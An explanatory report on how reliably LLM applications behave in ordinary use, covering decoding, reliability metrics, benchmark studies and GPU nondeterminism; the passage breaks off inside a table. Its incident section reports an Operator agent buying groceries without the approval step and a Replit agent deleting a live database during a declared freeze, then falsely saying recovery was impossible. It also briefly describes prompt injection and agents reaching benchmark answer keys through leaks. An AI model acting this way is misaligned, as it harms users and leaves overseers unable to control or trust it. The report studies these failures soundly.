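# Measuring how reliably LLM applications behave in ordinary use, and ranking the risks

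## What an LLM component is and how it can fail without an attacker

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes some text and computes what is likely to come next. Companies use it to build chatbots, coding tools and customer-service desks. The LLM component of such an application is the part that calls the model, together with its prompt, settings, tools and supplied documents. The component's reliability is how dependably it does what it should across repeated runs, different wordings, changing conditions and time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, drawing on long-standing engineering research on aircraft, reactors and railways.

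An LLM component can fail without an attacker, even when everyone uses it as its makers intended. It can give two customers with the same claim different answers, or pay the wrong claim. These failures stem partly from how a model produces text.

### From scores to text

A model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. For the text so far, it computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

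p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how even the probabilities are. A small program called the decoder picks one token and appends it to the text, and the computation repeats for the next token.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through an example in which a customer-support program has just received a refund request and chooses from a toy vocabulary of four next steps. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the four scores are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which sum to 19.125. The probability of looking up the order is therefore 12.182 / 19.125, or about 64%. Other temperatures give different probabilities for the same scores.

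| Next step | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

A "greedy" decoder always takes the most probable token, and here it would look up the order every time. A sampling decoder draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. At T = 1, a thousand identical requests would lead to about 19 denials, even though denial has by far the lowest score. Lowering the temperature makes such draws rarer, and near zero the procedure becomes greedy. (Even temperature zero does not guarantee identical output from a deployed system, because the scores themselves can shift slightly with the way the server processes a request.)

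The company that builds an application cannot always choose the temperature. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, returns an error if a customer sets a non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8. Customers who use Claude Fable 5 through Amazon's cloud must leave the temperature at 1.0 or unset, according to AWS's model card, *Claude Fable 5*.

### What the application adds

The prompt is everything the model receives in one call, and the context window is the limit on how much text the prompt and reply can contain together. Context windows have become large. Claude Fable 5.1 has a window of one million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, or roughly 2,500 pages at Anthropic's estimate of about 500 pages per 200,000 tokens.

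The user typically writes only a small part of the prompt. The developer writes a system prompt, which sets the tone, the task and the limits. Many applications also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model along with the question (Willison, 2024, *Accidental prompt injection against RAG applications*). The usual search ranks passages by similarity of meaning and always returns something, so the model receives the closest passage even when the documents do not cover the question. Some applications also have an input filter, which screens what users send, and an output filter, which screens the reply before anyone sees it. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from a Singapore government agency, describes both.

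Tools make the biggest difference to how serious a failure can be. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database query or a payment, that the application runs when the model's output asks for it. An agent is an application that repeatedly turns the model's output into an action, runs the action, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. Hydari and Iqbal trace the effect of a single differing token. In a chat it may change only a phrase, but in a refund agent it can turn "look up order" into "escalate case", which returns a different result and so changes the next prompt and everything after it.

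Finally, an application's developer usually rents the model from a provider over the internet and has limited say in how the provider runs it or for how long. Amazon, for instance, launched Claude Fable 5 on its service in June 2026 and commits to keeping it there only until June 2027.

### Where ordinary use ends

Non-adversarial conditions are those of ordinary use, where there may be typing errors, odd phrasing and broken tools, but no one is trying to cause a failure. Rabanser and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they limit their tests to natural variation and incidental faults.

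Customers often make innocent typos, such as "refnud for cancled flihgt". IMDA includes spelling errors among the variations that a test set should contain.

A customer who pushes for a refund that the fare rules do not allow is harder to classify. Many such customers believe they are in the right, or hope that asking a third time will help. Any service desk has to deal with them, so an assistant that gives way to repetition or anger has failed at its ordinary work. A customer who forges a medical certificate, or types a paragraph posing as an instruction from the airline, is trying to make the component fail. A customer who knows the claim is bad but keeps arguing falls in between. A tester reading the transcript cannot see what the customer believed, so a workable rule has to depend on the methods the customer used. It counts argument as ordinary use, and forgery and disguised instructions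 as attacks.

A component may also follow an instruction that happens to appear in a web page it reads. Willison reports a case close to this. A developer built a demonstration chatbot on the documentation for Willison's own software and asked it about the meaning of life. It replied in the voice of a witty gerbil. The release notes included the sample command "Pretend to be a witty gerbil", and the similarity search had ranked that passage as the closest match to the question. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone deliberately plants text for a model to follow. Nobody planted this command, so the case belongs to ordinary use, although the component would have behaved the same way if someone had.

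### Three incidents

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot for business owners, built on Microsoft's AI service and meant to draw on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the bot told reporters a business may take its workers' tips and may refuse cash, both of which are illegal. A tenant lawyer had also asked the bot a question about withholding rent. When the reporters sent it the same question twice, word for word, both replies differed drastically from the one the lawyer had received. The reporters suspected that the city was changing the system at the time, so this is weak evidence of randomness.

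The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reports that one reporter got the right answer from the bot, that landlords must accept housing vouchers, and that ten staff members who then asked the same question all got the same wrong answer. Rabanser and colleagues misreport this better-known detail of the case, writing that ten journalists asked the same question and received different wrong answers. The ten matching answers are a sign of consistency, even though they were wrong. The city added disclaimers and kept the bot running for almost two more years. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars, and that the city had taken it down by 4 February 2026.

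In the second incident, which was much smaller, an agent took an action its user had not approved. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf, in January 2025. The Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler, in an account reprinted by the NZ Herald, asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He had logged it in to grocery sites that held saved credit cards. A few minutes later, he received an alert from his card company. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, and the tip and fees brought the total to $31.43. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes an agent designed to ask for approval before submitting an order. OpenAI told Fowler that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". A safeguard that usually works still has a failure rate, and one successful demonstration gives little idea of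 what that rate is.

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database. The customer, Jason Lemkin, founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, and had spent nine days building an application by describing it to the agent in plain English. The database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr's site. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

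The agent also produced a message that recovery was impossible. Fortune (2025) reported that this was false and that Lemkin restored the data. Press accounts quoted the agent's statement that it had "panicked", but that statement is generated text like the rest of its output, not a record of what happened inside the model. A more useful explanation is that Replit used a single database for testing and live data at the time, and Lemkin's freeze existed only as words in a prompt, which change the probabilities of what the model produces but do not lock anything. On 20 July the agent broke a freeze again, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Replit has since separated the test and live databases, and states in its current documentation that the agent cannot modify the live one.

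### Failure, severity and risk

A failure is an output or action that falls short of what the application is supposed to deliver. The grader that decides this may be a program, a person or another model. The failure rate is the share of requests that end in a stated kind of failure under a stated operational profile. The operational profile is the mix of requests that the component meets in real use, with their frequencies. "The bot fails 2% of the time" has no definite meaning unless the reader knows which failures count and who is asking what.

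Severity is how much harm a failure does. Fowler lost about $31, while Lemkin for a time seemed to have lost the whole database. Risk depends on both how often a failure happens and how severe it is. Rabanser and colleagues point out that safety-critical industries assess the two separately, because a part that fails rarely but catastrophically may be less acceptable than one that fails often but harmlessly. A single accuracy score hides differences in severity because it counts a formatting slip and a deleted file as one error each.

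Measuring any of this requires a different kind of test from the one used for most software. A conventional test supplies an input and compares the output with one expected answer. That works for a tax calculation but not for a refund message, because "Your refund of $240 is on its way" and "We've sent $240 back to your card" are both correct and share only a few words. There are too many possible texts to list every acceptable one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of 20 tokens. An output can also be close to the expected answer and still be wrong. A database query that selects customers whose status is "active" differs by a few characters from one that selects those who are "active" or "pending", but it returns different people.

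So the tester has to write down what makes an answer acceptable and choose a grader to apply it. IMDA describes a trade-off between fixed rules and a model acting as judge. Fixed rules are cheap and give the same verdict every time, but they miss correct answers in unexpected words. A model can recognise a correct answer that is paraphrased, but its verdicts can vary between runs and can favour longer replies. For an agent, some of the best evidence is outside the text, such as whether the right amount reached the right account. Because the component may sample its output, passing a test once shows only that it can succeed.

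### An airline's refund assistant

An invented example illustrates these quantities. An airline runs a refund assistant that receives 100,000 requests a month. The airline rents the model from another company, and the system prompt sets out the job and the tone. For each request, the application retrieves the relevant fare rules, and the model can call tools to look up a booking, pay a refund or pass the case to staff. The report will compare three of the assistant's failures.

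- **Failure A** is a badly formatted reply. The decision is right, but the message arrives with stray symbols or a broken table, and some customers write in again.
- **Failure B** is the refusal of a refund that was due. The customer is out of pocket and may complain, give up or sue.
- **Failure C** is money sent on the wrong booking. A stranger receives the refund, the rightful customer does not, and the airline may have to pay twice.

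At this volume, a failure rate of 1% means 1,000 failed requests a month, and a rate of one in 10,000 means ten. The three failures also differ in how easily the airline would notice them. A simple program can detect most cases of A. Detecting B requires a grader that can apply the fare rules to the booking. C may come with a courteous, well-formatted message, and the airline would find it only by checking the payment against the booking.

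A chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer a wrong answer about bereavement refunds, which led to a lawsuit. The New York City official in charge of small-business services mentioned the case at a panel in March 2024 and said, "That can't happen to government," according to a recording quoted by The Markup. The Markup published its findings about the city's own chatbot the same month.

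## Reliability distinguished from capability

A refund assistant that pays the right amount in a demonstration has shown a capability, which is something it can do in at least some runs. Average accuracy is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over a set of tasks. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) report only this number. Reliability depends on how the failures are spread. An average over all claims doesn't show whether the assistant will handle a particular customer's claim correctly tonight and again tomorrow.

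### Two assistants that are both 90% accurate

Suppose the airline tests two versions of its refund assistant. One, Steady, fails on every group booking, which make up a tenth of requests, and handles all other requests correctly. The other, Erratic, has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt at any request, regardless of earlier attempts. At 100,000 requests a month, each version fails about 10,000 times.

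The airline can do more about Steady's failures than about Erratic's. Once its testers notice Steady's pattern, it can send group bookings to staff and leave the other 90,000 requests to the assistant. It has no such rule for identifying Erratic's failures, so staff would have to check every request, including the 90,000 that were right.

Two measures separate the versions. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a task has probability p of success on each run, and the runs are independent, then for that task:

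pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A test's score is the average over its tasks. For Steady, p is 1 on nine out of ten tasks and 0 on the other. For Erratic, p is 0.9 on every task.

| Runs (k) | Steady, pass@k | Steady, pass^k | Erratic, pass@k | Erratic, pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 99% | 81% |
| 5 | 90% | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | almost 100% | 35% |

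With a single run, both measures equal the accuracy. The gap between them widens as k grows, and it shows how much of the performance depends on luck. Pass@k is a sensible measure for a programmer who can test ten candidate solutions and keep one that works. Pass^k suits a refund desk better, because it gets only one attempt per customer.

In practice p is unknown, so a tester has to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. The usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If four of five runs succeeded, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% success rate gives 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

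Rabanser and colleagues argue that a model with a fixed, identifiable set of failures permits targeted debugging and safe deployment, while one with unpredictable failures does not. This is a little too strong, because majority voting can correct some unpredictable failures. If the airline ran Erratic three times on a yes-or-no decision and took the majority answer, accuracy would rise from 90% to 97.2%. Steady would gain nothing, because it would repeat its mistakes in all three runs. But voting triples the cost and works only where the airline can compare the answers before acting on them, so it does not help with an agent that sends money during the run.

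### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser and colleagues set out to score reliability separately from accuracy. They divided their four dimensions into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task agree in success or failure |
| | Trajectory, by type | Whether the runs use the same mix of actions |
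| | Trajectory, by order | Whether the actions come in the same order |
| | Resource | How steady the cost, time and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy when tools break, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data and tool formats change, relative to normal |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the share of successes |
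| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | How close stated confidence comes to the actual outcome, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How serious the breaches are when they happen |

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured only by the Brier score. The score excludes safety because averaging could hide rare catastrophes.

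The first version of the study, a February 2026 preprint, covered 14 models released over 18 months. The final version, for the ICML machine-learning conference later that year, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months. The researchers connected each model to tools and tested it as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service. In its airline tasks, which are close to the refund assistant's work, the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and issues refunds. Another team had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

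They report running each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allows it. To test robustness, they had GPT-4o write five rewordings of every task, made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data that tools returned. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. A language model judge checked for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

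The main finding is that reliability improved much less than accuracy over the 24 months. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and minimal on GAIA, possibly because GAIA's open-ended tasks offer more ways to fail. The three providers' models score similarly, so the researchers regard the lag in reliability as an industry-wide weakness.

Calibration and safety improved clearly in recent models, while outcome consistency stayed low. Across repeated runs, agents tended to choose the same types of action but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task, which is plausible, but they did not test it. On τ-bench, the newest models broke far fewer rules than the old ones,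 but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common breach for every model.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's live results page, describes what changed between the two versions. An audit of the program that ran GAIA found three ways an agent could get the answers. The answer key was in a folder the agent could open, file paths gave away the benchmark's name, and in many cases an agent went straight to a copy of the answers on the web. The team blocked all three and fixed a missing software component that had made every task with an Excel file fail. The leaks would have raised accuracy and the missing component would have lowered it, so the preprint's GAIA results deserve less weight than the final ones.

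The newest models in the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It has no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or the later Claude Fable models.

### A mistake in the consistency formula

The team also corrected its measure of outcome consistency, and the correction affects how to read the earlier results. The original formula survives in Princeton's *Methodology*. For a task run K times, of which a share p̂ succeeded, it was:

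consistency = 1 − s² / (p̂(1 − p̂))

Here s² is the sample variance, which measures how much the results differ from run to run. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. When every run succeeds or every run fails, s² is zero and the score is 1. When results are mixed, the score doesn't distinguish one mix of successes and failures from another. For yes-or-no outcomes, the sample variance always equals p̂(1 − p̂) multiplied by K/(K − 1), so the ratio is K/(K − 1) and the score is −1/(K − 1) for every mixed task. With five runs that is −0.25, which the software then raised to zero.

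The final version uses a different formula:

consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

| Successes in five runs | Original formula | Original, after raising to zero | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 or 1 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.04 |

Under the original formula, an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored no higher than one that succeeded three times. The average over all tasks was the share of tasks on which every run had the same outcome. *New Paper*, the essay in which Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan introduced the preprint, put outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. Under this formula, that means the agents had mixed results on between 25% and 70% of tasks.

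The corrected score distinguishes the two invented assistants well, giving Steady 1.00 and Erratic 0.64. But it is too high when there are few runs, because some sets of runs agree by chance. A task whose outcome is a coin flip should score zero, but it scores 0.2 on average with five runs and 0.33 with three. An agent that fails every time also counts as perfectly consistent, like the New York chatbot when it gave ten people the same wrong answer. The researchers intend this because they want to measure repeatability separately from success, but a reader who takes "consistent" to mean "dependable" will misread the results.

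A model can be much more capable than another but only slightly more consistent in its outcomes. In Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, Claude 3 Haiku, one of the oldest models in the study, succeeded in 20.5% of runs and scored 0.761 for outcome consistency. In *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 79.5% of runs, almost four times as often, and scored 0.829.

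The success rates on these pages appear to come from three runs per task, although the paper reports five. Five runs of 26 tasks would make 130 runs, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives 79.5%, 60.3% or 20.5%. Three runs would make 78, and 62, 47 and 16 successes out of 78 give those percentages. The consistency scores also fit three runs. Together, a model's success rate and consistency score nearly determine how many tasks it always passed, sometimes passed and never passed.

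| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Passed all three runs | Mixed results | Failed all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1–3 tasks | 7 tasks | 16–18 tasks |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 12–13 tasks | 6 tasks | 7–8 tasks |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 18–19 tasks | 5 tasks | 2–3 tasks |

The whole difference in outcome consistency between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 comes from one task out of 26, which is too little to support a trend. The share of tasks that a model passed every time (pass^3) rose from at most 12% for Claude 3 Haiku to about half for GPT-5.2 and about 70% for GPT-5.5. An airline choosing between these models would care much more about pass^3 than about outcome consistency.

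### Humanity's First Exam

τ-bench and GAIA are hard enough that a model may fail because it lacks the ability. A benchmark from Google tests reliability on tasks that ought to be easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, wrote 544 prompts that most people can answer, in 136 families of four closely related versions. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model must list the colour of the third letter of each word.

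Of the 18 models tested, the five best answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. All five reached 100% on family pass@4, which allows four tries, so each could solve every family. The strictest score, family pass^4, counts a family as solved only if all four tries at each of its four versions succeed, 16 runs in total. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

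The drop is much smaller than it would be if failures fell at random across prompts. If each run had a 97% chance of success regardless of the prompt, the probability of 16 successes in a row would be 0.97^16, or about 61%. Even at 98% per run, the probability would be only 72%, which is below the lowest score among the five.

The scores are higher than they would be if failures were random, because the failures cluster in a few families. Four runs of 544 prompts make 2,176 runs, so a 3% failure rate means about 65 failed runs. Spread at random over 136 families, those failures would affect about 52 of them. A typical top model had failures in only about 19 families, with three or four failed runs in each. Clustering also raises pass^k on any benchmark whose tasks differ in difficulty, because the average of p^k over the tasks, where p is a task's success rate, is higher than the average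 p raised to the power k.

So the best models fall between Steady and Erratic. Their failures are concentrated in certain families, but even there most runs succeed, with about 65 failures across 19 families of 16 runs each, or roughly one run in five. Repeated runs can therefore show someone testing an application where the weak spots are. One clean pass over a test set can be misleading, because a prompt that fails a fifth of the time will usually pass a single try.

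Some of the clustering comes from visual perception tasks, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less on these tasks than on text. An assistant that reads photographs of medical certificates therefore has a weakness that one working only with typed claims does not.

These scores do not measure the failure rate on easy tasks in general, because the exam is built from prompts that had already caused failures. In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues tried each candidate prompt four times on each of five models and kept it as the seed of a family only if at least one of the 20 tries failed. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to an ordinary person. The filter also lets in prompts that are only slightly unreliable, since a prompt with a 3% chance of failure per try has a 46% chance of failing at least once in 20.

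### Does capability bring reliability?

Rabanser and colleagues describe their four dimensions as independent of raw capability. They accept that the claim fails for a perfect agent, because an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent. They call this exception "practically vacuous", since current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

The corrected formula shows that accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be well before it reaches 100%. An agent with average accuracy a cannot score below (2a − 1)² on outcome consistency, however randomly it fails. This minimum is zero at 50% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Consistency can therefore vary independently of accuracy in the middle of the range, but very little near the top, where a company would want its refund assistant to be.

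In the team's own data, accuracy and overall reliability also rise together, with a correlation of 0.92 across the 15 agents on the tracker, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. However, the correlation with accuracy varies widely across the separate dimensions of reliability. It is 0.93 for predictability, 0.54 for consistency and only about 0.3 for robustness.

The high figure for predictability partly results from how predictability is calculated. An agent that claims complete confidence after every task gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. Overconfident agents therefore tend to score higher on predictability as they succeed more often, even if they have become no better at recognising their own mistakes. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, overall reliability rose from 0.81 to 0.89, and predictability accounted for nearly two thirds of the gain. Some of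 the improvement in predictability was real, because discrimination, which does not depend on accuracy in this way, rose from 0.57 to 0.72.

A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, questioned the preprint's equal weights, asked whether its metrics overlap, and pointed out that a model's own report of its confidence is weak evidence. The weights also affect the claim that reliability lags. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score and barely separates good agents from bad ones. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.98 for robustness on τ-bench, slightly above GPT-5.5's 0.97, because the accuracy of a model that rarely succeeds can't fall far when conditions get worse. With robustness nearly constant, the tracker's overall scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. Part of the flatness that Rabanser and colleagues found therefore comes from how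 their scale is built.

Part of reliability is separate from capability. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, the most consistent agent scores 0.72 with an accuracy of only 34.7%, while agents with accuracies of 71.5% and 74.7% score 0.67 and 0.63. The tracker's update for the final paper reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced, though the new models as a group were noticeably more accurate. Consistency also varies by task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it a consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. A company that tested the model on customer-service tasks and then used it for open-ended research would get much less consistent results than it expected.

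Much of the disagreement is about what "capability" means. If it means the best a model can do in several tries, Humanity's First Exam is strong evidence that reliability is separate. Kelly and colleagues report that 12 of its models have nearly the same family pass@4 (98.5% to 100%), while their family pass^4 ranges from 18.6% to 92.4%. If capability means average accuracy, the two are mathematically linked, because pass^k can never exceed accuracy and must approach 100% as accuracy does. The τ-bench counts are consistent with this, since the more accurate models passed many more tasks on every attempt. Better models do tend to be more dependable in the sense that matters to a customer. But a buyer cannot tell from accuracy how the remaining failures are spread, and two models with the same score may differ as much as Steady and Erratic.

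It is uncertain how long the distinction will matter. In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues describe ways they could be wrong. One is that accuracy may become so high that nobody minds how the few remaining failures are spread. They put that point at 99.9% to 99.999% for agents working alone where much is at stake, and doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. For the airline, those levels would mean between 1 and 100 failures a month. Another is that progress in reliability may be fast in absolute terms, even if it is slow relative to accuracy. If the trend in the preprint continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years, but they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. That is a reasonable guess, but neither benchmark can test it yet, because 26 tasks run a few times each are too few to distinguish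 99% from 99.9%.

How reliable an application needs to be also depends on who acts on its output. Rabanser and colleagues note that a programmer can tolerate an assistant that fails unpredictably one time in ten, because the programmer reviews each suggestion before using it. The same agent would be unacceptable if it paid refunds without review. For a tool that suggests ideas, producing the same output on every run would be a fault.

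## Why the same input gives different outputs

When a component like Erratic gives two answers to one request, the difference can enter in two places. The decoder may have drawn different tokens from the same probabilities, or the server may have computed slightly different probabilities. (If a booking changed between the runs, the model received a different input, which is a separate matter.)

Sampling is deliberate, and a tester can control it. The decoder draws tokens using a pseudo-random number generator, which turns a starting number, the seed, into a series of numbers that look random but are always the same for a given seed. Hydari and Iqbal show that even with sampling, two copies of a model produce the same text, token for token, if they share weights, prompt, settings and seed and compute the same probabilities. Computing the same probabilities is the hard condition to meet, because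 the seed has no effect on the server's arithmetic.

### From rounding to a different word

Computers round most fractions. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. The next number after 1 that BF16 can hold is about 1.0078, so the hardware rounds any sum between them to the nearer one. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which, because of this rounding, the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 depends on the order of addition.

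- Adding the small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which again rounds down to 1.

In FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 significant binary digits, both orders give the same result for these numbers. A model computes each score by adding up long lists of products, so the order of addition can affect the result at many points.

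*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by Horace He published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why the order of addition changes between runs. It rejects the common explanation that a graphics processor (GPU) does many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. The routines that a model normally uses to generate text do not work this way. When He repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

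The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. To use its processors efficiently, a server handles several customers' requests together in a batch. If the batch is too small to give every processor core a whole sum to add up, the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the partial totals. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The scores for an airline customer's message can therefore depend on how many other requests the provider is handling at that moment, although no data passes between requests. Engineers call a GPU routine, or kernel, batch-invariant if a request gets the same result from it at every batch size, but most kernels don't have this property.

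These differences are usually too small to matter. If a token has probability p at a temperature of 1, a small change in its score changes the probability by about p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%, so the probability of an almost certain token hardly changes. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) checked this by running prompts 50 times in batches of 2 to 16 and recording the ten most likely tokens at each step. The scores varied by similar amounts across the probability range, but the probabilities varied noticeably only between about 0.1 and 0.9. For roughly 90% of recorded tokens, the probability varied by less than 0.01%.

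A greedy decoder changes its choice only when two tokens are nearly tied in probability. Yuan and colleagues reported an example. On one hardware set-up, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the decoder picked a different word.

Once one token differs, the model is continuing from different text, and the outputs diverge. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through a small Llama model, first one at a time and then in ordinary batches. The two outputs for a request often began with hundreds of matching tokens, but after the first mismatch, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

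### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Horace He tested this explanation on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. At temperature zero, 1,000 requests to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". (Both are true, since Queens is part of the city.) When He used batch-invariant kernels, which remove the suspected cause, all 1,000 texts were identical, which is strong evidence for the explanation.

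The fix makes models run more slowly. In a test with a smaller model, a batch of work that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the new kernels, and 42 after some improvement. Within weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a faster version for SGLang, a widely used serving program. Gond and colleagues still measured 24% to 36% lower throughput in SGLang's deterministic mode. In one of their tests, a server was handling 11 requests, only one of which needed repeatable output. Switching on the mode slowed all 11, and total throughput fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.

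LLM-42 generates text with the ordinary fast kernels, then rechecks recent tokens in groups of a fixed size so that the recheck always adds numbers in the same order. It keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the recheck, and regenerates the rest. It rechecks only requests marked as needing repeatable output. In the test with 11 requests, it generated 911 tokens per second. The results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, so the speed gain on larger models is uncertain. The later paper *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) examines whether extra training can reduce near-ties by widening the gap between the leading tokens.

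### How far test scores move

Yuan and colleagues measured how much all this affects accuracy by running four small models with greedy decoding on 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four), and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
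|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points needs careful interpretation because AIME'24 has only 30 questions. Each is worth 3.33 points, so the standard deviation amounts to fewer than three questions. If each answer had an independent 50% chance of being correct, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points. The same model's score varied by about one point on the 500 questions of MATH500.

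Many of this model's answers may have been unstable even though its average score was steady, because gains and losses cancel in a total. One point on MATH500 is about five questions, but around 108 questions decided by independent coin tosses would produce the same standard deviation. In BF16, over 90% of the model's MATH500 outputs diverged at some point between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

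The outputs of the two models that reason at length before answering varied most. These models write much longer texts, so near-ties between tokens have more chances to occur, and Yuan and colleagues found that their most likely tokens often have similar probabilities. The effect of batch size is less clear. Fu and colleagues saw more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues saw more in smaller ones.

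FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. Someone who only wants a stable score can instead average over many answers. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each AIME question, the average accuracy varied by less than one point between configurations in either format.

### What to compare across runs

"The output changed" can mean several things. Suppose the refund assistant receives the same request five times, and the correct outcome is a payment of $240 on booking K7Q2.

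| Run | Actions | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up booking, read fare rules, pay $240 on K7Q2 | Your refund of $240 is on its way |
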